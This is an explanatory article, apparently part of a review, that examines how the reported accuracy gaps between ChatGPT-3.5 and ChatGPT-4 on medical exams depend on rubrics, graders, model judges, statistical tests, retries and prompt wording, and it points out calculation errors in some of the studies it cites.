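The gap between the two versions is nearly twice as large when only the first diagnosis counts as when all ten do. ChatGPT-3.5 often listed the right disease but didn't rank it first, and counting all ten diagnoses hides that weakness. Longer lists don't always help the weaker model more, though, since they helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than Flash Lite.

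None of the three gaps, which are nine, eight and five cases, is statistically significant. A test with 52 cases would miss a real gap of 15 points more often than not. The results are compatible with a lead as large as on multiple-choice exams or with almost no lead.

### Whether these gaps can be compared with multiple-choice gaps

ChatGPT-4 led ChatGPT-3.5 by 10 to 18 points in average scores and correct diagnoses on these written tests, compared with 19 to 33 points on the multiple-choice exams. However, in most tests that used the same questions in both formats, the stronger model's lead seemed to grow when the models had to write their own answers, at least for newer pairs of models.

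The two sets of gaps are not directly comparable, partly because the questions differ in difficulty and subject, and partly because they are scored differently. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but under a rubric both versions earn marks for whatever they both do well. In the sample question that Strong and colleagues published, naming the right diagnosis earned 2 of the 12 points. If both versions summarised that patient perfectly and only ChatGPT-4 named the disease, the gap would be 17 percentage points, compared with 100 on a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis.

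Ratings are even harder to convert into an accuracy. On the 180 questions from the 33 physicians, 39% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies were completely correct, and 58% were at least nearly all correct. If a rating of 1 counts as 0% and a rating of 6 as 100%, the mean rating of 4.4 becomes 68%. These three percentages are for the same replies, and each measure would give a different gap between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

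The written scores also depended on graders' judgment rather than an official key. The graders were Stanford faculty, physicians scoring replies to their own questions, or physicians deciding whether a diagnosis was close enough. A stricter grader would lower both versions' scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Comparing the chatbots with people avoids some of these problems, because both were graded on the same scale. On the Stanford cases, as on the licensing exams, ChatGPT-3.5 usually scored lower than the students and ChatGPT-4 usually scored higher. But the Stanford students were in their first two years, so they were easier to beat than students about to graduate.

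The two versions can also be compared by how much of ChatGPT-3.5's shortfall ChatGPT-4 made up. On the multiple-choice exams, ChatGPT-4 made 30% to 71% fewer errors. It lost 56% fewer marks on the Stanford cases, and its average rating on the melanoma and immunotherapy questions was about 60% closer to the maximum. On the Japanese case reports, it missed 30% fewer diagnoses when only the first suggestion counted and 36% fewer when all ten did. The comparison is rough because a lost mark on a rubric is not equivalent to a wrong answer. But all four written results fall within the multiple-choice range, which suggests that the smaller gaps in points are at least partly due to how the tests were scored.

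## Why open-ended answers are hard to score

A written answer's score depends on the rubric, the grader and which quality is being graded. In some studies, these choices affect the score about as much as the choice between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

### What earns a mark

Strong and colleagues published a question from their Stanford exam cases with its rubric and ChatGPT-4's graded answer. The patient is a 32-year-old man with HIV who has a headache, a fever and confusion. The candidate must summarise the case in at most 200 words and name the most likely diagnosis.

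| Feature of the summary | Points |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | 1 |
| HIV infection | 1 |
| Headache, fever and confusion | 1 each |
| A descriptive term such as "progressive" or "constant" | 1 |
| Fast heartbeat or low blood pressure | 1 |
| Any other relevant finding from the examination | 1 |
| Raised white blood cell count | 1 |
| Normal CT scan of the head | 1 |
| Infection of the central nervous system as the leading diagnosis | 2 |
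| More than 200 words | −2 |
| Completely irrelevant details | −1 each, at most −3 |

ChatGPT-4 earned all 12 points for content but lost 2 for length, so it scored 10, or 83%. Its answer has about 208 words, and the last sentence takes it over the limit. That sentence recommends treatment under professional guidance and further tests, such as a lumbar puncture. The question asked for neither, but doctors usually confirm meningitis with a lumbar puncture, so a colleague might have found the sentence useful.

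The penalty for length is as large as the reward for the correct diagnosis. A 190-word summary with all the same facts and a diagnosis of migraine would also have scored 10. This weighting may be reasonable in an exercise on summarising, but readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a model was wordy or missed a dangerous infection.

The rubric also leaves graders some discretion. ChatGPT-4 mentioned that the patient's haemoglobin was normal, and the grader deducted no points for it. A stricter grader might have called this irrelevant and scored the answer 9.

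### Answers that are partly right

Baskaran and colleagues gave GPT-4 British licensing questions without answer options and classified its answers as correct, incorrect or indeterminate. An indeterminate answer either showed partial understanding or was clinically reasonable but not the official answer. When GPT-4 was given the options, none of its answers were indeterminate.

| GPT-4 without options, 191 questions | June 2023 | December 2024 |
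|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 156 |
| Indeterminate | 19 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 42 | 23 |
| Score if indeterminate answers count as wrong (%) | 68.1 | 81.7 |
| Score if they earn half a mark (%) | 73.0 | 84.8 |
| Score if they count as right (%) | 78.0 | 88.0 |

The researchers counted these answers as wrong. Counting them as right would halve the format gap, from 20 points to 10 in the first round and from 12 to 6 in the second. It would also reduce GPT-4's improvement between the rounds from 14 points to 10.

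Neither rule suits all 19 answers. For the woman with Graves' disease, "hyperthyroidism" shows partial understanding of the diagnosis. Carbimazole is a reasonable treatment, but the answer key has propranolol. Many examiners would give a mark for carbimazole but not for "hyperthyroidism", and the published counts do not separate these two kinds of answer.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used a different rule, under which an answer that lacked a necessary detail was simply incorrect. One example question asks which vitamin is important for blood clotting. "Fat-soluble vitamins" is incorrect because the answer must specify vitamin K, while "phylloquinone", a chemical name for it, is correct. "Hyperthyroidism" would probably be marked incorrect under this rule. However, the graders used the official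 answer only as guidance, so they could accept a medically sound alternative that the British study would have counted as wrong.

### Who grades

In the British study, one doctor categorised the answers and referred doubtful ones to a senior author. *Assessing Generative Pretrained Transformers (GPT) in Clinical Decision-Making* (Lahat, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) had enough graders to compare their ratings. Four senior physicians and four residents, who were still in specialist training, scored both models' answers to 176 questions on emergency medicine, internal medicine and medical ethics, rating five qualities from 1 to 5.

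| Quality | GPT-3.5, residents | GPT-3.5, seniors | GPT-4, residents | GPT-4, seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Relevance | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Help with decisions | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Completeness | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| **Average** | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

On average, the seniors rated GPT-3.5 about 0.3 points higher than the residents did, and GPT-4 about 0.4 points higher. These gaps were about as large as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, which was about 0.3 points among the residents and 0.4 among the seniors. The comparison between the versions is fair because both groups graded both models. If seniors had graded only GPT-3.5 and residents only GPT-4, the newer model would have seemed no better.

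Lahat and colleagues suggest that the seniors gave higher ratings because they had more experience with complex cases and better critical skills. But better critical skills could just as easily lead to lower ratings. With only four people in each group, one or two generous seniors might also explain the difference.

**Cohen's kappa.** Group averages do not show whether graders agree about individual answers. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two graders mark the same 100 answers:

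| | Grader B: right | Grader B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: right** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Grader A: wrong** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.80. If each had marked 70 answers right at random, they would both have marked an answer right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is therefore 0.58, and

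κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On a common scale, 0.52 is "moderate".

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers are right. Suppose the same graders mark a better model's answers, both accept 90, and each rejects a different five of the other ten. They now agree on 90% of the answers instead of 80%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa falls to −0.05. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which presents a Japanese medical test, reports a similar result. Two physicians reviewing the test's grading criteria gave the same verdict 93.7% of the time, yet kappa was close to zero because they had approved almost everything. A study of the two ChatGPT versions could therefore report a lower kappa for ChatGPT-4 even if the graders disagreed less often about its answers.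 Reporting the raw agreement as well avoids this misunderstanding.

**Blinding** means hiding from the graders which model wrote an answer. In 2023, doctors who followed the subject knew that GPT-4 was the newer, paid model, and a grader who expects it to be better may be more willing to accept its unclear answers. About 10% of GPT-4's written answers in the first British round were indeterminate. If two equally good models each gave that many indeterminate answers, a grader who accepted all of one model's and rejected all of the other's would create a gap of about 10 points.

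Lahat and colleagues do not say whether their graders knew which model had written each answer. Even without the names, the graders might have guessed from the length of the answers. When asked how to manage necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection of soft tissue, GPT-4 gave 12 bullet points and GPT-3.5 gave nine. Some later studies of written reasoning blinded their graders. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one such study, a trial of doctors working with GPT-4.

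### Which quality the graders score

A model can do well on one measure of reasoning and badly on another. In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), Stephanie Cabral and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 21 senior physicians and 18 residents at two Boston hospitals. Each doctor worked through one of 20 cases, and GPT-4 worked through all 20. Each case had four stages, from the patient's first complaint to the test results, and at each stage the doctors and GPT-4 listed and justified possible diagnoses.

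The graders used R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. It covers the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading one and the discussion of alternatives. They also recorded whether a response contained incorrect reasoning. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives these results:

| | GPT-4 | Senior physicians | Residents |
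|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated chance of scoring 8 to 10 (%) | 99 | 76 | 56 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning (%) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 2.8 |

GPT-4 scored highest for reasoning, but its responses contained incorrect reasoning about five times as often as the residents' did. These results are compatible because R-IDEA scores mainly reflect how full and orderly an explanation is. A response can discuss several diagnoses, justify each one and still get one of the justifications wrong. A fuller explanation also contains more statements that could be false, which may partly explain why the residents made so few errors.

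The error rates are based on small samples. GPT-4 gave 80 responses, one for each of four stages in 20 cases, so its 13.8% error rate represents 11 responses. The residents' 2.8% represents two of 72. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), an article from one of the hospitals, reports that the difference between GPT-4 and the residents was statistically significant. GPT-4 and the senior physicians made errors at nearly the same rate. GPT-4 and the doctors also did about equally well at including the correct diagnosis, so a study that graded only the diagnoses would have found little difference between them.

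Even with the same scale, researchers may define a high score differently. Cabral and colleagues set the threshold at 8, while *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* set it at 7. In the rheumatology study, 80% of the scores for GPT-4 without extra training counted as high. The model's median score was 7.5, and at least three-quarters of its scores were no higher, so a threshold of 8 would have reduced the 80% to 25% or less.

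### Language models as graders

Large studies produce more written answers than doctors can reasonably grade. Nananukul and Kejriwal collected 30,912 in their main test without answer options. They used a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and spent about $105 on all the judging in their study.

Philipp and colleagues published their full instructions for such a judge. They told the model to act as a medical expert and gave it the same rules and examples as the human graders. It then received a question, the official answer as guidance and five models' answers. It had to label each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if it lacked the expertise to decide, and the software accepted only those labels.

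The questions came from German medical students' flashcards, each with one missing term to fill in. Five models answered 3,800 of them, for a total of 19,000 answers. Ten physicians each graded all the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians graded each remaining answer, and a third stepped in when they disagreed.

On the core set, any two physicians agreed about 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. The team then compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, and each of nine model judges with the majority view of all ten. These are the results for the physicians and five of the judges:

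| Grader | Agreement with the majority of physicians (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A single physician, on average | 88.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2 | 0.33 |

The best judge did almost as well as a physician. Combining five judges by majority vote brought almost no improvement. The test was demanding in one respect, because the team chose 80% of the questions from those that no model had answered in exactly the words of the key. But the answers were only about one term long, so the results may not apply to a page of clinical reasoning.

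*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, summarises earlier findings that model judges can favour answers because of their position in the prompt, because they are longer, or because the judge wrote them. Philipp and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers. For each of the five models that had both answered and judged, they compared its verdicts on its own answers with those of judges from other model families. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than those judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Qwen3-4B accepted its own less often, by 4 points. Judges also tended to favour other models from their own family.

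Some of this bias may have causes other than favouritism. A judge that grades all answers leniently will also be lenient with its own, and the comparison does not subtract this general leniency. A model may also accept its own wrong answer because it repeats the same factual error when grading. Whatever the cause, a bias of 8 to 16 points is about as large as the gaps between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on written tests, so neither version would be a good judge in a comparison of the two.

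The judges also rarely signaled uncertainty by abstaining. The typical physician abstained on 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less overall, and the two best never did. Researchers therefore can't rely on a judge's abstentions to find the answers that a doctor should check.

**Checks on a judge.** Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. It saw the question, the text of the official answer and the model's answer, and returned a verdict with a short reason. In the researchers' checks, it accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the hidden correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a hidden wrong one. These are the easy cases, though, and they make up only 14% of the answers. Accepted answers also contained 71% of the words in the official answer on average,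 and rejected ones 21%. But a good judge should sometimes disagree with word matching, because researchers use a judge to do what word matching can't.

In the most relevant check, a human expert reviewed 25 acceptances and 25 rejections and agreed with 49 of the 50. The expert rated the other one borderline; the judge had accepted "DNA damage" where the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. Partly right answers like this were also hard to score in the British study.

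This is weaker evidence than it looks because the expert was a veterinarian, not a physician, and saw the judge's verdict and reason before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The sample is also small, so even with no errors among 25 rejections, as many as 11% of the judge's rejections could be wrong. An error rate that high would explain only 5 or 6 of the 31 points that the models lost without options.

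The expert also thought two of the 50 answer keys looked wrong. A judge that compares answers with a key will usually repeat the key's mistakes, and checking whether the judge follows the key correctly won't reveal those mistakes.

Open-ended answers are easier to grade when the rubric splits them into small factual items. Burke, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Ability of a Large Language Model*, used ChatGPT-3.5 to grade notes that 168 medical students had written after interviewing an actor playing a patient. For each of 85 items, it decided whether the note contained a particular fact, such as shortness of breath, in any wording. Although ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 58% on licensing exams, it made errors on just 1.0% of the 14,280 grading decisions, compared with 7.2% for the actors, who normally grade the notes. The actors were trained for the case but were not doctors, and the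 task did not require ChatGPT-3.5 to judge whether the students' reasoning was sound.

### HealthBench

OpenAI used the same approach on a much larger scale in HealthBench, a test it released in May 2025. The model has to reply to the last user message in each of 5,000 conversations about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations partly with AI and partly by having people try to expose models' weaknesses, and selected them for difficulty. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese test, reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

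Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. GPT-4.1 checks whether the reply meets each one. A reply's score is the points earned, minus penalties, divided by the points available, and the model's result is the average score over all conversations.

Suppose the woman with Graves' disease asks about treatment because she hopes to become pregnant. With invented criteria, two replies might score as follows:

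| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against becoming pregnant for at least six months after radioactive iodine | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the choice of tablet matters in early pregnancy | 8 | No | Yes |
| Advises her to see her specialist before trying to conceive | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the name of a suitable blood test | 2 | No | Yes |
| Tells her to stop her current tablets without asking a doctor | −8 | No | Yes |
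| **Score** | | 15/25 = 60% | 17/25 = 68% |

Reply B contains dangerous advice but scores higher because its other points outweigh the penalty. *ClinConsensus* calls this compensatory scoring and instead requires a reply to meet a threshold of criteria. HealthBench's physicians could partly prevent the problem by setting large penalties, but the overall score still doesn't show whether a model lost points for omissions or for harmful advice.

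OpenAI reported scores of 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. This main comparison leaves out the original GPT-4, so it doesn't show the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16% is the share of available points it earned on conversations that OpenAI had chosen to be hard, not the share of its replies that were right. Scores were lower when OpenAI used the worst of several replies instead of the average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the drop at a third.

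Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the most advanced models, though they could improve older models' replies, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because a busy doctor's short reply can be safe and correct but still miss many criteria, while a long reply has more chances to meet them.

To check GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI compared its verdicts with those of physicians using a measure called macro-F1. For criteria marked as met, the measure combines the share of the physician's verdicts that the judge also reaches with the share of the judge's verdicts that the physician confirms. It does the same for unmet criteria and averages the two results, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. A perfect match would score 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, according to *EvidenceAgentBench*. *MeditronFO*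 (2026), a project to build medical language models, calculated a score of 0.672 for physicians compared with one another.

Critics can object that agreeing with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other is not a high standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases OpenAI used for this check. OpenAI's researchers replied that this disagreement is "inherent in the exercise", because doctors have different ideas of a good reply. That is a fair answer for random disagreement, which largely averages out over thousands of criteria. A judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict is a bigger problem, because its errors all push the score in the same direction.

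*MeditronFO* found such a difference after replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. The new judge agreed with physicians almost as well (0.698), but it scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the 1,000 hardest conversations. The replies were also new, but the paper attributes the difference to the judge, partly because the model scored higher with little reasoning than it had in OpenAI's test with a lot of reasoning.

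The agreement figures did not show this, partly because they cover only 34 widely used criteria, on which several physicians had given verdicts. Gemma was more lenient on the criteria written for individual conversations. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction would remove it. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them. A shift of 7 points is too small to reverse GPT-4o's 16-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it could easily change the order of two closely matched models.

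## How firm the reported gaps are

Even with perfect grading, a reported gap between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 may partly reflect chance, the way the researchers ran the test, or what was in the models' training data. Chance matters little for a gap of 25 points on several hundred questions, but more for small gaps. A few papers contain statistical errors even for large gaps.

### Why the same questions need a paired test

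In most comparisons, both versions answer the same questions, so their results are not independent. A question about a common disease is easy for both, and both may get an ambiguous one wrong. The ordinary chi-square test for comparing two percentages assumes the results are independent, as they would be if each version had answered its own random sample of questions.

*Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, gives the example of 36 patients who each had two kinds of heart scan. It uses McNemar's test because both scans examined the same hearts. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to assessing medical AI, describes the same test for two models that classify the same data.

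McNemar's test uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, because the others don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each would be right on about half of these questions. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the actual one would be in that case.

Many papers give only the two totals, which do not reveal the split. For the Peruvian exam, however, Flores-Cohaila and colleagues also published a kappa of 0.38 between GPT-3.5, with 139 correct answers out of 180, and GPT-4, with 155. That is enough to work it out. The agreement expected by chance is

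*p*ₑ = (139 × 155 + 41 × 25)/180² = 0.697

and turning the formula for kappa around gives the observed agreement:

*p*ₒ = 0.697 + 0.38 × (1 − 0.697) = 0.812

The versions therefore agreed on about 146 questions and differed on about 34. Since GPT-4 had 16 more correct answers, the 34 must split into 25 and 9:

| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 right** | 130 | 9 | 139 |
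| **GPT-3.5 wrong** | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| **Total** | 155 | 25 | 180 |

No other whole numbers fit, since 32 disagreements would give a kappa of 0.41 and 36 would give 0.34. The paper's breakdown by difficulty gives the same split. Among the 92 easy questions, GPT-4 correctly answered eight that GPT-3.5 missed and missed one that GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Among the 86 moderate questions, those counts were 17 and eight. Both versions missed the two hard questions.

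McNemar's test divides the square of the difference between the two counts by their sum:

χ² = (25 − 9)²/(25 + 9) = 7.5

The p-value is 0.006, so a split at least this uneven would be rare if the versions were equally good. An ordinary chi-square test on the totals gives 0.03. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the paired analysis narrows the 95% confidence interval for the gap from 1–17 points to 3–15 points.

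The exact form of the test uses coin-toss probabilities directly and gives p = 0.009 for Peru. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, this form is too conservative. It should find a difference in 5% of cases where none exists, but the rate is barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The mid-p form, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, comes closer to 5% and gives p = 0.006 for Peru.

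Flores-Cohaila and colleagues inferred from the pattern of agreement that GPT-4's improvement came from better reasoning, not randomness. The paired test supports their claim that the improvement wasn't random, but it can't show whether GPT-4 reasoned better or simply knew more medicine.

GPT-4 missed 6% of the questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly on the Peruvian exam, and about 8% on both the German and Brazilian exams. On the Peruvian exam, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 in surgery (28 vs. 27 out of 33) and emergency medicine (16 vs. 14 out of 16).

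### Two p-values that cannot be right

Even when a paper reports only totals, a reader can work out the largest p-value consistent with them. In the second British paper, Baskaran and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered 130 of 191 questions without answer options in June 2023 and 156 in December 2024. They give McNemar's p-value for this improvement as 1.00, which would mean no evidence of change.

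GPT-4 got 35 questions wrong in the second round, so it can have switched from right to wrong on at most 35. If it did so on all 35, it must have switched from wrong to right on 61. Even this split, the least favourable one possible, gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The paper's own results by competency show what the value should have been. For each group of questions, only one split fits both the change in the score and the reported p-value:

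| Competency | Correct without options, June 2023 and December 2024 | Reported p-value | Implied questions gained | Implied questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 48, 52 | 0.125 | 4 | 0 |
| Investigation | 17, 19 | 0.687 | 4 | 2 |
| Core medical knowledge | 23, 27 | 0.344 | 7 | 3 |
| Management | 22, 32 | 0.052 | 16 | 6 |
| Pharmacology and prescribing | 20, 26 | 0.146 | 9 | 3 |
| **All questions** | 130, 156 | 1.00 | 40 | 14 |

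A split of 40 to 14 gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The abstract lists the incorrect value of 1.00 next to a p-value of 0.027 for the multiple-choice questions, so a reader would conclude that GPT-4 had improved only when it was given the answer options, although its improvement without them was more than twice as large.

The study of 109 USMLE Step 2 practice questions, in which ChatGPT-4 answered 95 correctly and ChatGPT-3.5 answered 52, has a similar problem. Its abstract gives the p-value as 0.035, but its results section gives 0.35, which would make the 39-point gap statistically insignificant. A misplaced decimal point may explain the discrepancy, but both values are far too high. Even if ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered all 14 questions that ChatGPT-4 missed, ChatGPT-4 would have correctly answered 57 that ChatGPT-3.5 missed, and the p-value for that split is below one in a million.

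Both errors make a real improvement look doubtful, so anyone sorting these studies by p-value would have discounted two of the clearer results.

### Asking the same question again

ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. To measure this, Funk, Hoch and colleagues entered 450 AMBOSS questions into each version three times, always in a new chat (*ChatGPT's Response Consistency*, 2024).

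Total scores changed little between runs. ChatGPT-3.5 scored between 57.1% and 58.4%, ChatGPT-4 between 84.9% and 86.4%, and the gap stayed between 26 and 29 points. Individual answers varied much more, but the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals. ChatGPT-3.5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 121 questions (27%), and ChatGPT-4 on 66 (15%).

Funk and colleagues call ChatGPT-4 more consistent because it was right all three times on 78% of the questions, compared with 45% for ChatGPT-3.5. Much of that 33-point gap comes from accuracy, since a version that is wrong all three times is also consistent. ChatGPT-4 was always right or always wrong on 85% of the questions and ChatGPT-3.5 on 73%, a gap of 12 points.

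These figures also help to explain why GPT-4 missed some questions in Peru, Germany and Brazil that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. On average, a second run of ChatGPT-3.5 would miss about 40 of the 260 questions it got right in the first, or 16%, and correctly answer about as many that it had missed. GPT-4 missed only 6% to 8% of the questions that GPT-3.5 got right on the three exams. Some of these misses may reflect real weaknesses, but they can be explained without assuming that GPT-4 had become worse at any particular topic.

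One run of each version is enough for McNemar's test, because random changes in the answers add disagreements in both directions. Gaps measured on small tests are still unreliable. If answers change at the rates Funk and colleagues found, repeating the whole comparison would typically shift the gap by a little under 2 percentage points on 450 questions, but by about 5 on 50.

### Retrying only the wrong answers

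Some researchers let the chatbot retry questions it got wrong. This raises the score even with the same model and prompt, because some retries are right by luck, and lucky right answers from the first attempt are never retested.

The three runs by Funk and colleagues show how large this effect can be. The table uses their counts to score the same answers under five different rules:

| What counts as correct | ChatGPT-3.5 (%) | ChatGPT-4 (%) | Version gap (points) |
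|---|---|---|---|
| The answer in a single run, on average | 57.7 | 85.7 | 28.0 |
| Right at the first try or on one retry | 66.7 | 90.6 | 23.9 |
| Right at least once in three tries | 71.8 | 92.4 | 20.7 |
| Right at least twice in three tries | 56.4 | 86.9 | 30.4 |
| Right all three times | 44.9 | 77.8 | 32.9 |

The 28-point gap between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on these 450 questions depends on the scoring rule. Allowing two retries narrows it to 21 points, because ChatGPT-3.5 has more wrong answers to retry. Requiring three right answers widens it to 33.

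In their Peruvian study, Flores-Cohaila and colleagues re-asked the questions that each model got wrong, but left the results out of their main scores. They first repeated each question without instructions. If the answer was still wrong, they asked ChatGPT whether it was sure and told it to pretend to be a junior doctor. If it was wrong again, they repeated this prompt but specified a Peruvian junior doctor. GPT-3.5's errors fell from 41 to 12 and GPT-4's from 25 to 4. Counting the corrected answers would raise GPT-3.5's score to 93.3% and GPT-4's to 97.8%, narrowing the gap from 8.9 points to 4.4.

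The researchers attributed the corrections to the role-play and added context. Their design can't show this, because they never tried the same prompts on questions ChatGPT had answered correctly, where expressing doubt might have led it to change a right answer. Asking "Are you sure?" only after a mistake also gives a strong hint. On a five-option question, a blind guesser who never repeats an answer has a 60% chance of being right within three tries. By comparison, GPT-3.5 corrected 71% of its errors and GPT-4 corrected 84%.

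This effect is called **regression to the mean**. Unusually bad results are partly due to bad luck, which tends not to repeat. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving a good answer, rated 6, to any question, and otherwise gives a bad answer, rated 2. Of 100 answers, about 20 will be bad. If the researchers repeat only those 20 questions, about 16 will now get a good answer, and the average rating will rise from 2 to 5.2. The model has not improved, and repeating all 100 questions would again produce about 20 bad answers.

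Goodman and colleagues did something similar with questions from 33 physicians. ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 36 of the questions had scored 1 or 2 out of 6. When they asked 34 of these again 8 to 17 days later, the average score rose from 1.6 to 3.9, with 26 scores going up, seven staying the same and one going down. They suggested that OpenAI's updates and user feedback had improved the chatbot, and did not discuss regression to the mean.

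Luck probably explains part of the rise but not all of it. If ChatGPT-3.5's answers to physicians were about as stable as its answers to the AMBOSS questions, luck alone would have brought the average back to roughly 2.6, accounting for 1 point of the 2.3-point improvement. This estimate is rough because the questions and scoring were different. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT that winter, and the physicians rating the second answers presumably knew they were second attempts. Repeating some of the well-rated questions too would have shown how much of the rise was luck.

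The comparison with ChatGPT-4 in the same paper is sounder, because the team repeated all 44 questions on melanoma and immunotherapy, whatever their first rating. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't affect the rise in the average from 5.2 to 5.7, though it does affect the finding that 24 of 31 imperfect ratings improved, since those 31 were selected for being imperfect.

### The wording of the prompt

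The gap also depends on the instructions given with each question. In *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants*, Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested each version on a midterm and a final exam on the digestive system from a Taiwanese medical school. They gave the questions with and without an instruction to act as an expert medical educator and justify the answer step by step, and ran each combination five times.

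The exams mixed multiple-choice questions, short answers, cases and images. The researchers also divided them into questions that test memory and questions that require students to apply what they know:

| Questions | GPT-3.5 without, with instruction (%) | GPT-4 without, with instruction (%) | Version gap without, with instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm, memorization | 63.5, 73.2 | 87.7, 91.0 | 24.2, 17.7 |
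| Midterm, application | 56.6, 69.7 | 77.1, 80.6 | 20.6, 10.9 |
| Final, memorization | 56.6, 64.3 | 86.5, 91.1 | 29.8, 26.8 |
| Final, application | 67.6, 64.9 | 89.2, 94.6 | 21.6, 29.7 |

On the midterm memorization questions, the instruction cut the gap from 24 points to 18. It also narrowed the gap in the next two groups but widened it by 8 points on the final exam's application questions. That group had only 37 questions, so 8 points is a difference of three questions per run.

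Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. In one table of overall scores, the gap on the final exam narrows from 29.2 to 27.6 points with the instruction, but in another it widens from 27.3 to 28.0. The second table's percentages fit exams of 97 and 102 questions, although each exam had 100 according to the paper. The students' scores by question type are identical for both exams, even though the students averaged 89% on the midterm and 80% on the final.

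The very small p-values in this study come from comparing five runs with the instruction to five without it. They show that the difference would probably recur on the same questions, but not that the instruction would help on a different exam. Still, the midterm results suggest that a few words of instruction can help GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, so a study that uses only questions without instructions may overstate the gap between the two versions for someone who wrote prompts carefully.

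### Updates, browsing and missing dates

A researcher can control the prompt but not which model OpenAI ran as "GPT-4" on its website, and that model may have changed between the two British rounds.

Not every change over time is an update, however. Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, asked ChatGPT-4 the same questions about bowel disease at the start of their study, after 15 days and after 180 days:

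| Correct answers | Start | Day 15 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 multiple-choice questions | 46 | 47 | 43 |
| 51 true-or-false questions | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| **All 102 questions** | 93 | 94 | 93 |

ChatGPT-4's score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 92% to 84% between day 15 and day 180. The researchers describe this as drift in the model, which may well have changed in that time, but these answers are not good evidence of it. Seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Over all 102 questions, the score after six months was the same as at the start.

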